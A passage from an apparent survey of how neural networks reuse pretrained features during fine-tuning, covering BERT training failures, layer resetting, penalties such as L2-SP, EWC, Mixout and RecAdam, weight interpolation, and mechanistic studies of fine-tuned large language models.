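In one failed run on another small task, they found that all inputs produced nearly identical CLS activations. This would explain why training gets stuck. Suppose that every input gives the same activations $h$ and that the network gives both answers a probability of 50%. In a batch with eight examples of each class, the gradient for the head is then

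$$(8 \times 0.5 - 8 \times 0.5)\,h = 0.$$

Half of the examples push the head one way and half push it the other way. The layers below also receive conflicting signals.

In *GRAIN*, Bui, Yao and Wang (2026) looked for such cancellation by splitting each batch into two random groups. They counted a step as cancelled if the groups' gradients were small and pointed in conflicting directions. This happened in 43% of the steps of a failed RTE run and 12% of the steps of a successful one. The comparison is partly circular, because failed runs have small gradients anyway. The failure could also cause the cancellation, since a network that gives every input the same answer is right on one class and wrong on the other.

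Better evidence comes from an intervention by Bui and Wang, who gave correctly classified examples little weight early in training and gradually more later. This raised RoBERTa's average accuracy on RTE from 76.2% to 83.6% and reduced the standard deviation to 1.6 points. It's still unclear where in the network the gradients vanish. Mosbach and colleagues saw large gradients in the pooler and head of failed runs, but *Robust Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models through Adapters* (2021) reports vanishing gradients in those layers too, in the smaller BERT-Base.

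Similar failures occur in much larger networks. Bui and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, to answer biomedical questions. Its accuracy over ten seeds averaged 46%, with a standard deviation of 19 points. The standard deviation for Qwen2-7B, a model of similar size, was only 0.5 points. They used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices. A run can therefore fail without overwriting any pretrained weight, although the added matrices can still change how the network behaves.

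### Random weights in the top layers

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the pretrained weights in BERT's top layers are worth keeping. They reset the pooler and the top one to six of BERT-Large's 24 layers to random values, choosing the number of layers separately for each dataset, and then fine-tuned the whole network with corrected Adam. The table gives average scores over 20 seeds, after either the usual three passes or longer training.

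| Training data | 3 passes: all layers kept | 3 passes: top layers reset | Longer: all layers kept | Longer: top layers reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 69.5 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 73.1 |
| MRPC | 90.8 | 91.4 | 90.5 | 91.0 |
| CoLA | 63.0 | 63.9 | 62.4 | 61.9 |
| MNLI, 1,000 examples | 52.2 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 68.8 |
| QNLI, 1,000 examples | 78.6 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 82.1 |
| QQP, 1,000 examples | 74.0 | 77.2 | 77.4 | 77.6 |

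The 14-point gain on MNLI is well established, since the test set has 9,800 examples. The 3.1-point gain on RTE is less certain because it corresponds to only about four of the 139 sentence pairs in the test set.

Most of the gains disappeared with longer training, and on MNLI only 1.3 points remained. Zhang and colleagues suggest that BERT's top layers are too specialized for the pretraining task, so fine-tuning first has to undo some of what they learned. Three passes through 1,000 examples take only 96 steps, which leaves little time for this. With up to 3,200 steps, a network that keeps its pretrained top layers can adapt them and nearly catch up. Consistent with this, resetting the top layers made the training loss fall faster and reduced how far their weights moved during fine-tuning.

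In He and colleagues' experiments on COCO, randomly initialized networks needed longer training to catch up with pretrained ones. The opposite is true of BERT's top layers, where pretrained weights need more training than random ones and so are a worse starting point.

If random weights do at least as well in the top layers, the new task doesn't need the features those layers had learned. So fine-tuning doesn't reuse features throughout BERT, though it may still reuse them mainly in the lower and middle layers. Features from lower layers can also pass through a layer reset to random weights, because each BERT layer adds its result to its input. The head therefore still receives information from at least 18 pretrained layers, much as it did when Merchant and colleagues attached it to a lower layer.

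The benefit of resetting the top layers depends on the pretrained network. For RoBERTa-Large, the reset raised the RTE score from 78.2 to 83.5 and reduced the standard deviation from 12.1 to 1.4, so much of the gain probably came from preventing failed runs. ELECTRA and BART did slightly worse on RTE after the reset.

### Which layers matter for transfer

Resetting more of the network shows where pretraining does help. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) kept the lowest layers of BERT-Base, reset all the layers above them and fine-tuned the whole model. They varied how many layers they kept, and trained on 500 to 50,000 examples from SST-2 or QNLI, or 500 to 5,000 from CoLA.

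The early layers generally contributed most, and their contribution was usually larger when there was more training data. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that with a large dataset, the network can learn substitutes for its middle and upper layers, while with a small one it still depends on the pretrained ones. When they reset or kept blocks of three layers, nearly all the benefit for QNLI came from the first four layers, while the middle layers mattered more for SST-2 and the benefit for CoLA was spread more evenly.

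On all three tasks, diagnostic probes on the first six layers predicted the labels hardly better than chance, yet keeping those layers and resetting the rest raised accuracy substantially after fine-tuning. An early layer can be useful because later layers build on its features, even if a simple classifier can't predict the labels from them.

Tamkin and colleagues shuffled the order of the layers before fine-tuning to test whether the layers merely provided a better start. Shuffling preserves each layer's weights, including their statistics and anything else that makes a single layer easy to train. If those properties explained the benefit of pretraining, the order should matter little. But on average the shuffled networks did only slightly better than networks whose layers all had random weights.

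This is strong evidence for reuse, because most of the benefit depended on each layer receiving the kind of features it had learned to process. All the networks kept BERT's pretrained word embeddings, so the experiment tests only what the layers add. With 5,000 examples, training for ten passes instead of three made little difference, so slow learning doesn't easily explain the gap. Still, ten passes are only about 6,000 steps, and networks with random layers might improve with much longer training.

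## Does keeping weights near their pretrained values help?

Even if forgetting doesn't cause BERT's failed runs, it may lower accuracy in the runs that succeed. Several methods try to prevent forgetting by keeping the weights close to their pretrained values during fine-tuning. They all assume that this also preserves the pretrained features.

### Decay towards the starting point

Fine-tuning usually includes weight decay, a penalty of $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|w\|^2$ that pulls every weight towards zero. This limits overfitting, but it also pulls the network away from what pretraining found. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed pulling the weights towards their pretrained values instead. Their penalty, L2-SP (SP stands for "starting point"), is

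$$\Omega(w) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|w_{\text{old}} - w^0_{\text{old}}\|^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|w_{\text{head}}\|^2,$$

where $w^0_{\text{old}}$ holds the pretrained weights. The head has no pretrained values, so it still decays towards zero.

They fine-tuned 101-layer ResNets on three sets of photographs. To measure forgetting, they put the original head back on each fine-tuned network and tested it on the pretraining task, which was Places for the indoor scenes and ImageNet for the other two sets.

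| Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, weight decay | Accuracy, L2-SP | Points lost on old task, weight decay | Points lost on old task, L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6 | 84.2 | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4 | 85.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Caltech-256, 30 images per class | 81.5 | 83.5 | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Caltech-256, 60 images per class | 85.3 | 86.4 | 16.9 | 3.6 |

L2-SP improved accuracy on every new task, and on Caltech-256 it helped more when there was less data. Freezing some of the lower layers also improved ordinary fine-tuning, but no number of frozen layers matched L2-SP. The result on dog pictures is the least surprising, because those pictures come from ImageNet and the pretrained features are bound to suit them.

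The test with the old head can exaggerate forgetting, since fine-tuned features may keep the old information in a form that the old head can't use. Li and colleagues also measured how well each unit's original activations predicted its activations after fine-tuning on the dogs. With L2-SP, the original activations still explained about 60% of the variation in the highest layers. With weight decay they explained much less, and some important changes appeared even in the first layers.

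### Stiffer springs for important weights

L2-SP holds every pretrained weight equally hard, although some matter more than others. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, takes this into account. They designed it for networks that learn several tasks in turn and have to stay good at all of them. A large network can solve a new task B with many different settings of its weights, so one of those solutions probably lies close to the solution for the old task A. To find it, EWC minimizes

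$$L_{\text{new}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w^0_i)^2,$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on task B and $w^0$ holds the weights learned on task A. The penalty works like a spring on each weight, and the weight's Fisher information $F_i$ sets the stiffness:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_w(y \mid x)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right].$$

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to each weight in proportion to its Fisher information, which is large if a small change in the weight strongly affects the probabilities that the network gives to answers on the old task. Near a minimum, the Fisher information equals the second derivative of the old loss, so the penalty estimates how much the old loss would rise. The argument for the penalty is Bayesian. The probability distribution $p(w \mid D_A)$ contains everything the old data imply about the weights,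 and EWC approximates it with a normal distribution centred on the old weights and narrow for the important ones.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, with a different fixed shuffle of the pixels for each task. With plain training, the network soon forgot the earlier shuffles. An equal penalty on all weights reduced forgetting of the first task but prevented the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network retained the first task and learned the second. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) ran a replication, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, on shuffled and rotated digits. They confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting, though the network learns new tasks slightly less well.

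In transfer learning, Fisher information has made much less difference. When Li and colleagues added it to L2-SP, accuracy on the new tasks was the same or up to 0.4 points lower, and accuracy on the old tasks fell by only 0.4 to 0.6 points less than before. They suggest that Fisher information matters less when only the new task counts. Another likely reason is that two sets of photographs conflict much less than two random shuffles of the same pixels.

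### Two weights and two tasks

Suppose a network has two weights, and pretraining has set them to (4, −1). The loss on the old task is

$$\tfrac12 (w_1 - 4)^2 + \tfrac18 (w_2 + 1)^2,$$

so the first weight matters four times as much as the second, with Fisher values of 1 and 1/4. The new task depends only on the sum of the weights, with loss $\frac12(w_1 + w_2 - 6)^2$. Any two weights that add up to 6 solve it. The table shows where training ends if every penalty has strength 1.

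| Penalty | Final weights | New loss | Old loss | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| Weight decay | (2, 2) | 2 | 3.13 | 3.61 |
| L2-SP | (5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.41 |
| EWC | (4.5, 1) | 0.13 | 0.63 | 2.06 |

Without a penalty, both weights receive the same gradient and rise by 1.5. With L2-SP, they rise only two thirds as far. The new task doesn't constrain the difference between the weights, so L2-SP leaves it at its pretrained value of 5, while weight decay shrinks it to zero. Weaker weight decay also shrinks the difference if training runs long enough. The weights then end near (3, 3), which solves the new task but gives an old loss of 2.5.

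EWC puts most of the change on the second weight, where changes harm the old task less. It damages the old task exactly as much as L2-SP does, but its loss on the new task is a quarter of L2-SP's. Yet it moves the weights almost as far as training with no penalty does. The example favors EWC because the Fisher values describe the old loss perfectly, which they don't in a real network.

### Random swaps and a fading penalty

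Mixout, the method that Lee and colleagues tried on BERT, has no explicit penalty. At each training step, it picks neurons at random with probability $p$ and temporarily returns their outgoing weights to the pretrained values. To keep the average right, it enlarges the deviation of all the other weights. If a weight has moved from its pretrained value $u$ to $w$ and escapes the swap, the network uses

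$$u + \frac{w-u}{1-p}.$$

With $p = 0.9$, for example, a weight that has moved by 0.01 is back at its pretrained value in nine steps out of ten and is 0.1 away from it in the tenth. The further a weight has moved, the more noise this adds, and noise usually raises the loss. For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with at least a minimum curvature $m$ everywhere), Lee and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least

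$$L(w) + \frac{m\,p}{2(1-p)}\,\|w-u\|^2 .$$

Mixout therefore resembles L2-SP with a strength that depends on the curvature of the new loss. In the two-weight example, Mixout with $p = 0.5$ that swaps each weight independently has the same average loss as L2-SP, so its best solution is also (5, 0). A real network's loss is not convex, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to BERT.

Over 20 runs of BERT-Large on CoLA, Mixout raised the average score from 38.8 to 57.9, but raised the best score only from 63.3 to 63.8. Most of the gain therefore came from preventing failed runs. A version with slightly fewer swaps reduced the number of failed runs from seven to one. On the much larger SST-2, where runs rarely fail, Mixout combined with decay towards the pretrained weights scored 93.5, compared with 93.4 for ordinary fine-tuning.

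RecAdam, from Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Recall and Learn*, starts from EWC. BERT's pretraining data are often unavailable or too large to use for calculating Fisher values, so Chen and colleagues treat all the values as equal. This turns EWC's penalty into that of L2-SP. They then let it fade during training:

$$L = \lambda(t)\,L_{\text{task}} + (1-\lambda(t))\,\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|w-w^0\|^2, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}} .$$

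With $k = 0.1$ and $t_0 = 250$, the penalty's share falls from 99% at about step 204 to 1% at about step 296, after which RecAdam is ordinary fine-tuning.

Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights raised BERT-Base's average over eight GLUE tasks from 83.2 to 84.3. The gain was 1.7 points on tasks with fewer than 10,000 examples and 0.4 points on the others. Chen and colleagues started these networks from random weights, but the penalty pulled the weights close to their pretrained values within the first few steps, so the results don't show that pretrained weights are unnecessary.

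The gains are also less certain than they look. Chen and colleagues chose $k$ and $t_0$ for each task from 20 combinations and reported scores on the validation data. The largest gain, 3.3 points on RTE, corresponds to about nine of 277 sentence pairs. Because $\lambda(t)$ also shrinks the early training steps on the new task, RecAdam may work partly as a longer warm-up. Fine-tuning pretrained weights on the same schedule without the penalty would show how much the penalty contributes.

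### The same penalties with a corrected optimizer

The Mixout experiments used the version of Adam that takes early steps that are too large. Zhang and colleagues re-tested two of the penalties on BERT-Large with the corrected version, again over 20 runs. The table gives average scores, with the best setting for each task under the uncorrected optimizer. Scores under the two optimizers come from different test examples, so only comparisons under the same optimizer are exact.

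| Task | Uncorrected: ordinary | Uncorrected: decay to pretrained | Uncorrected: Mixout | Corrected: ordinary | Corrected: decay to pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 56.5 | 57.0 | 64.3 | 69.5 | 69.6 |
| MRPC | 83.4 | 86.2 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| STS-B | 82.4 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| CoLA | 38.8 | 48.1 | 57.9 | 63.0 | 63.4 |

With the correction, decay towards the pretrained weights made no noticeable difference. Mixout's effect became small and inconsistent. It scored slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning on MRPC (90.4) and slightly better on STS-B (89.2). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the penalties had mostly been making up for the faulty optimizer.

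Fine-tuning BERT on MNLI first helped most on RTE, raising the score from 69.5 to 81.8. This changes the pretrained weights before RTE training begins, so staying close to them can't be essential for good accuracy on RTE.

The re-test didn't include EWC or RecAdam. It also measured only accuracy on the new task, so the penalties may still preserve old abilities. The missing Adam correction doesn't explain L2-SP's gains on photographs, because Li and colleagues trained with gradient descent and momentum, which doesn't need that correction.

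### Halfway between two networks

Instead of restraining the weights during training, one can fine-tune normally and then move the weights part of the way back. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, call this WiSE-FT. If $\theta_0$ holds the pretrained weights and $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned ones, the final network has the weights

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1 .$$

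They started from a large CLIP model with a head built from class names (a "zero-shot" classifier) and fine-tuned all of it on ImageNet. They recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the test images.

| Test images | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures) | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
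| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Average of the five OOD tests | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning raised in-distribution (ID) accuracy by 9.6 points and lowered average out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy by 4.8 points. The network with weights halfway between the pretrained and fine-tuned values kept the whole ID gain and was more accurate than either of those networks on every OOD test. On six further distribution shifts, it beat the fine-tuned network by 1.7 to 23.2 points, while its ID accuracy was at most 0.3 points lower.

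The reason is easiest to see when fine-tuning changes only the linear head, because averaging the weights of two linear heads exactly averages their outputs. Wortsman and colleagues found that the pretrained and fine-tuned classifiers often make different mistakes, and that the pretrained one is more confident on OOD images while the fine-tuned one is more confident on ImageNet. The average therefore tends to follow whichever classifier is more reliable for a given image.

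When fine-tuning changes all the layers, averaging the weights no longer averages the outputs. A network that computes $vbx$ gives the same answers with $v = b = 1$ as with $v = b = -1$, but halfway between these settings both weights are zero, so every output is zero. Interpolation can therefore work only if the loss stays low along the straight line between the two networks. On ImageNet and all five OOD sets, accuracy along the line was never below the corresponding weighted average of the accuracies at its ends. Neyshabur and colleagues found a similar basin between networks fine-tuned from the same weights, but here one end of the line is the pretrained network itself.

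Interpolating from the pretrained weights requires a pretrained network with a working head, which most pretrained image networks lack. For these networks, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) interpolates between a linear-probed network and the LP-FT network instead. The method also works for text generators. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) mixes the weights of early and late checkpoints from the same fine-tuning run to combine the early checkpoint's varied answers with the late checkpoint's accuracy.

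Wortsman and colleagues also compared interpolation with a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights, using a smaller CLIP model. Interpolation gave a better combination of ID and OOD accuracy than any penalty strength, learning rate or training length they tried. Only another form of weight averaging, over the steps of a single run, did as well. So it matters how a network is kept near its pretrained weights, which suggests that distance alone is a poor guide to accuracy.

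### What distance leaves out

For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, the output changes by about

$$\Delta f \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_i}\,\Delta\theta_i .$$

A very small distance guarantees a small change in the output, but at the distances typical of fine-tuning, the direction also matters. Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed this by adding random noise to the weights of a network that played the video game Breakout. The score suffered less when they concentrated the noise on weights with low Fisher information than when they spread it evenly. But noise confined to directions that should have had no effect by this measure still lowered the score, so Fisher information isn't a reliable guide either. They conclude that EWC underestimates the importance of some weights.

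Rescaling a neuron's weights, like swapping two neurons, can move a network far from its pretrained weights without changing its outputs. If a neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones on unchanged, halving its outgoing weights cancels the effect of doubling all its incoming ones. L2-SP would penalize this harmless change.

Chen and colleagues measured forgetting in BERT only by distance from the pretrained weights. RecAdam penalizes that same distance, so a smaller value shows that the penalty works but not that BERT retains more of what it learned in pretraining. Testing how well the network still predicts hidden words, as Mosbach and colleagues did, would be more informative.

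Lee and colleagues pretrained a small network on one set of handwritten digits, fine-tuned it on another, and measured how far the weights moved and how much the network forgot about the first set. Raising Mixout's swap probability brought the final weights closer to the pretrained ones but did not reduce forgetting, as accuracy on the first set fell from 99.2% to about 72.3% at every probability. With dropout, which temporarily removes neurons, a higher probability moved the weights further away and made the forgetting worse.

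A penalty on distance can still protect features if it covers the right weights. Boursier and Flammarion also tested L2-SP in the 2026 simulations where LP-FT only delayed the damage. L2-SP kept the 20 old features nearly intact, learned the missing one and had a much lower test error than full fine-tuning or LP-FT, though it needed many more passes through the data. But this worked only when the penalty covered the feature layer and not the output weights. Penalizing all the weights made the results substantially worse, probably because the output weights have to change a lot before the network can use its new feature. Boursier and Flammarion say L2-SP suits their setting unusually well because the old features there are already perfect. If a task needs small corrections to the old features, the penalty would hinder them.

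## How well reuse findings predicted the internals of fine-tuned large language models

The experiments on image networks and BERT suggest that fine-tuning a large language model that generates text should preserve most pretrained features, make most of its changes near the output, and need only a small update. Researchers have since tested all three predictions for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers, and for reinforcement learning, which usually lets the model generate its own answers and makes the ones that score well more likely.

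### Old features at new strengths

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, looked for features that survived fine-tuning in Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer model with about a billion weights that already followed instructions. Chopra fine-tuned all the weights on one task at a time and compared the activations for the same test examples before and after. Chopra compared the activations directly, and also after using a sparse autoencoder, the tool Lim and colleagues had applied to CLIP, to break them down into a few directions from a large dictionary. This dictionary came from the model before fine-tuning and stayed fixed. The table gives cosine similarities after 2,000 training examples.

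| Fine-tuned on | Compared | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Activations | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| | Dictionary features | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | Activations | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 |
| | Dictionary features | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | Activations | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 |
| | Dictionary features | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |

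Chopra concludes that the features changed a lot even though the activations stayed stable. The upper rows do overstate the stability, because a component that all activations share can keep the cosine high even if the rest changes. But the lower rows probably exaggerate the change in features. The autoencoder sets a feature to zero when it falls below a threshold, so with a threshold of 1, a feature that falls from 1.05 to 0.95 appears to vanish completely.

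A low score also means only that the old features are active to different degrees on the same inputs, as the reweighting account predicts. The model may still be able to compute them. A fixed dictionary, however, would have no separate entry for a new feature. The result therefore qualifies the claim that most features survive but doesn't refute it.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, avoided the fixed dictionary by training a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that builds one dictionary for two models at once. Each feature has a direction $w_{\text{base}}$ in the original model and a direction $w_{\text{tuned}}$ in the fine-tuned one. Their relative size,

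$$\frac{\|w_{\text{tuned}}\|_1}{\|w_{\text{base}}\|_1+\|w_{\text{tuned}}\|_1},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries, is 0.5 for a feature that both models share equally and 1 for a feature that only the fine-tuned model has. In Qwen models with 4 and 7 billion weights, most features scored close to 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning added more specialized features than reinforcement learning on the same data.

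However, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that crosscoders tend to miss features that only one model has, because a shared feature helps to reconstruct both models' activations. The large majority of features near 0.5 is therefore partly a product of the method. The difference between the two kinds of fine-tuning is more reliable, since the same bias affects both.

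Shi and colleagues also directly changed the features that reinforcement learning had made more active on questions that only the fine-tuned model answered correctly. Disabling these features made the fine-tuned model worse, and strengthening them in the original model made it better, even on unseen tasks. The original model's later layers could evidently already use these features, which is good evidence for reweighting.

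### What probes and similarity scores left out

Probes and similarity scores had shown what fine-tuned BERT still encoded and where its activations changed, but not which mechanism produced its answers. Finding the mechanism requires changing something inside the network and checking whether the answer changes. The head-removal experiments on BERT did this but didn't establish what the important heads computed.

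Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, simplified the problem by using small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance. One model learned in pretraining to count a given letter in a string, and in nearly all its examples that letter was "a". They then fine-tuned it to count "b" on strings that always contained one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

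The fine-tuned model seems to have relied on a pattern in its training strings, since it failed on strings without that pattern. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting only 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count "a" and reduced accuracy on the new task. Jain and colleagues call these neurons a "wrapper" around the old ability. A higher learning rate sometimes changed the underlying computation too, so the learning rate affects how much of it survives.

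They also tested small language models that wrote children's stories. Fine-tuning discouraged plot twists, and in one version only 12% of the stories still had one, the same share as in a control model pretrained without twists. They then trained both models to write twists.

| Training steps | Model that had learned twists before | Control model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
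| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The faster recovery shows that part of the ability survived, even though it didn't appear in the stories. The ability may still have been damaged, because a damaged version would also speed up recovery.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence for a full-sized model, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They gave LLaMA-7B sentences that put seven objects in seven boxes, such as "The apple is in box F", and asked what one of the boxes contained. They used path patching to find the attention heads responsible for the model's answers.

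1. Run the model on a prompt and record the probability of the right object.
2. Run it on a second prompt with random boxes and objects, and record the activations.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace what one head sends to a later part of the model with its value from the second run.
4. If the probability of the right object drops sharply, keep that head, then look for the heads that feed into it.

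Prakash and colleagues discarded the attention heads that contributed little, which left a circuit of 72 heads. Some of these heads find the position of the correct box in the text and pass it on, and others use that position to retrieve the object. They then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average and tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

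| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, all heads | Accuracy, the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored at most 1%. The candidate circuit came from the pretrained model, not the fine-tuned one, so this experiment provides much of the test that the BERT pruning studies lacked.

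The circuit recovers 88% to 89% of the arithmetic models' accuracy, but the original LLaMA already reaches 80% of that accuracy, so the figure overstates how much of the improvement the circuit explains. The old circuit alone accounts for 6 or 7 of the 16 points that fine-tuning on arithmetic added. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. Fine-tuning therefore improved the old mechanism and also brought in heads that it hadn't needed before. The feedforward layers stayed fully active in every test, so part of the improvement may come from them.

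The earlier work predicted that most features would survive fine-tuning. It also partly anticipated the wrapper, since a BERT that encodes semantic roles without using them resembles a model that still counts "a" while answering about "b". Prakash and colleagues cite Merchant, Kovaleva, Kumar, and Zhou and Srikumar. Jain and colleagues cite Kumar, Lovering and Trivedi, but neither Merchant nor Yosinski. Chopra cites none of the earlier transfer studies, even though MNLI was one of their main tasks.

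### Change near the output

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tested the second prediction in 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 text models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The models included BERT, several generative transformers and two non-transformers, Mamba and RWKV. Billa measured how much the activations changed at seven depths, using Procrustes distance and CKA, and fitted a line to the results. The change grew towards the output in 189 of 190 ordinary runs. None of the runs used a randomly initialized head, so such a head can't have caused this pattern.

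The slope of the line depended on the training objective. In BERT-base, the slope was 0.26 when the model continued training to predict hidden words and 1.09 when it was trained to predict whether one sentence follows another. In eight of nine models, the slope tended to be steeper for objectives whose gradients differed more from those of the pretraining objective.

Architecture mainly affected how many layers changed during fine-tuning. The last layer accounted for 41% of the measured change in BERT-base, 47% in Pythia, 69% in Mamba, 98% in GPT-2 and nearly all of it in OPT. These shares come from centered kernel alignment (CKA), which depends mostly on the largest components of the activations, so a few very large activations could hide changes in the lower layers of GPT-2 and OPT.

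The upper layers might change most only because they receive larger weight updates. To test this, Billa rescaled every layer's update to 0.1% of the size of its weights after each training step. GPT-2 and BERT use a sequential design, in which each layer's feedforward step works on the output of its attention step, while Pythia and CodeGen use a parallel design, in which both steps work on the same input. The contrastive objective in the table trains a model to produce similar activations for two versions of the same sentence and dissimilar activations for different sentences.

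| Model | Design | Objective | Slope, ordinary updates | Slope, equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | sequential | hidden words | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| BERT-base | sequential | contrastive | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 | sequential | next word | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | sequential | contrastive | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| Pythia-160M | parallel | next word | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M | parallel | contrastive | 0.42 | −0.11 |
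| CodeGen-350M | parallel | next word | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel | contrastive | 0.40 | −0.15 |

With equal updates, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 tests on sequential models but in only 3 of 8 on parallel ones, and one of those three was barely above zero. This difference doesn't seem to be stable across model sizes. At about ten times the size, Pythia, a parallel model, had a slope of 0.27 on next-word prediction, while OPT, a sequential model, had a slope of 0.10.

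A positive slope with equal updates still doesn't prove that the upper layers adapt more. Each layer takes its input from the layer below, so changes accumulate. If every layer added an independent change of the same size, the total after 12 layers would be $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5, times the change after the first. The activations themselves can also grow with depth, which makes a change of the same size relatively smaller. The profile therefore shows where the effects of fine-tuning appear, which may not be in the layers that adapted most.

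Billa didn't test instruction tuning, but Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a similar profile for it in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*. In OLMo2-32B, the CKA score between the original and instruction-tuned models stayed above 0.98 through layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The weights also changed most near the top. But the layers that change most are evidently not always the most useful to train. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2-7B on school mathematics, training only the middle layers gave 37.5% accuracy, while training all of them gave 28%. Training only the top or bottom fifth did worse.

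Changes to the lowest layers can matter most in a fine-tuned language model. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) restored the pretrained weights of a fine-tuned 32-layer model, four layers at a time. On one training set, restoring the lowest four layers reduced the score to 9.8, while restoring any other four left it between 55 and 58. The lowest layers were the most sensitive on four of the five training sets. Neyshabur and colleagues had found roughly the opposite in image networks, where restoring the lower layers usually did the least harm.

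Chopra reports another exception, in which training a model to refuse harmful requests disrupts more features in early layers than in late ones. The count behind this claim is weak because Chopra examined ten features for each unusual direction of change, and layer 7 had three such directions while layer 22 had one. The similarity scores show the usual pattern, with a larger change in layer 22.

The earlier studies were therefore right about activations. Billa treats the pattern as a known result for BERT and cites Merchant, Yosinski, Neyshabur and Kumar. But it was wrong to infer that one can generally leave the lower layers alone, an assumption behind many practical recipes. Merchant and colleagues' parsing results had already pointed to an exception.

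### Low-rank updates and sparse updates

The third prediction led directly to a method. LoRA, which grew out of the finding that fine-tuning has a low intrinsic dimension, replaces a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ with

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and $r = 16$, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%.

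*TopoTuner* (Erol, Hariprashad and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Across nine combinations of model and task, LoRA came within one point of full fine-tuning in six, was 1.8 points better in one, and was 5.0 and 7.3 points worse in the other two. LoRA's small update was therefore usually, but not always, enough to roughly match full fine-tuning.

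Full fine-tuning left most weights close to their pretrained values, with 8% to 35% of them changing by more than a millionth, depending on the model and task. Erol and colleagues also measured how the structure of each attention matrix changed by treating its rows as points and comparing how those points clustered before and after training. They used this measure to decide which matrices to freeze in later runs. Freezing the matrices that had changed most worked better than freezing those that had changed least, so here too the amount of change was a poor guide to which matrices needed training for the task.

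Reinforcement learning produces a different kind of small update, one that leaves most weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights hadn't changed. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread over nearly all the matrices, although *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds most of them in the middle layers.

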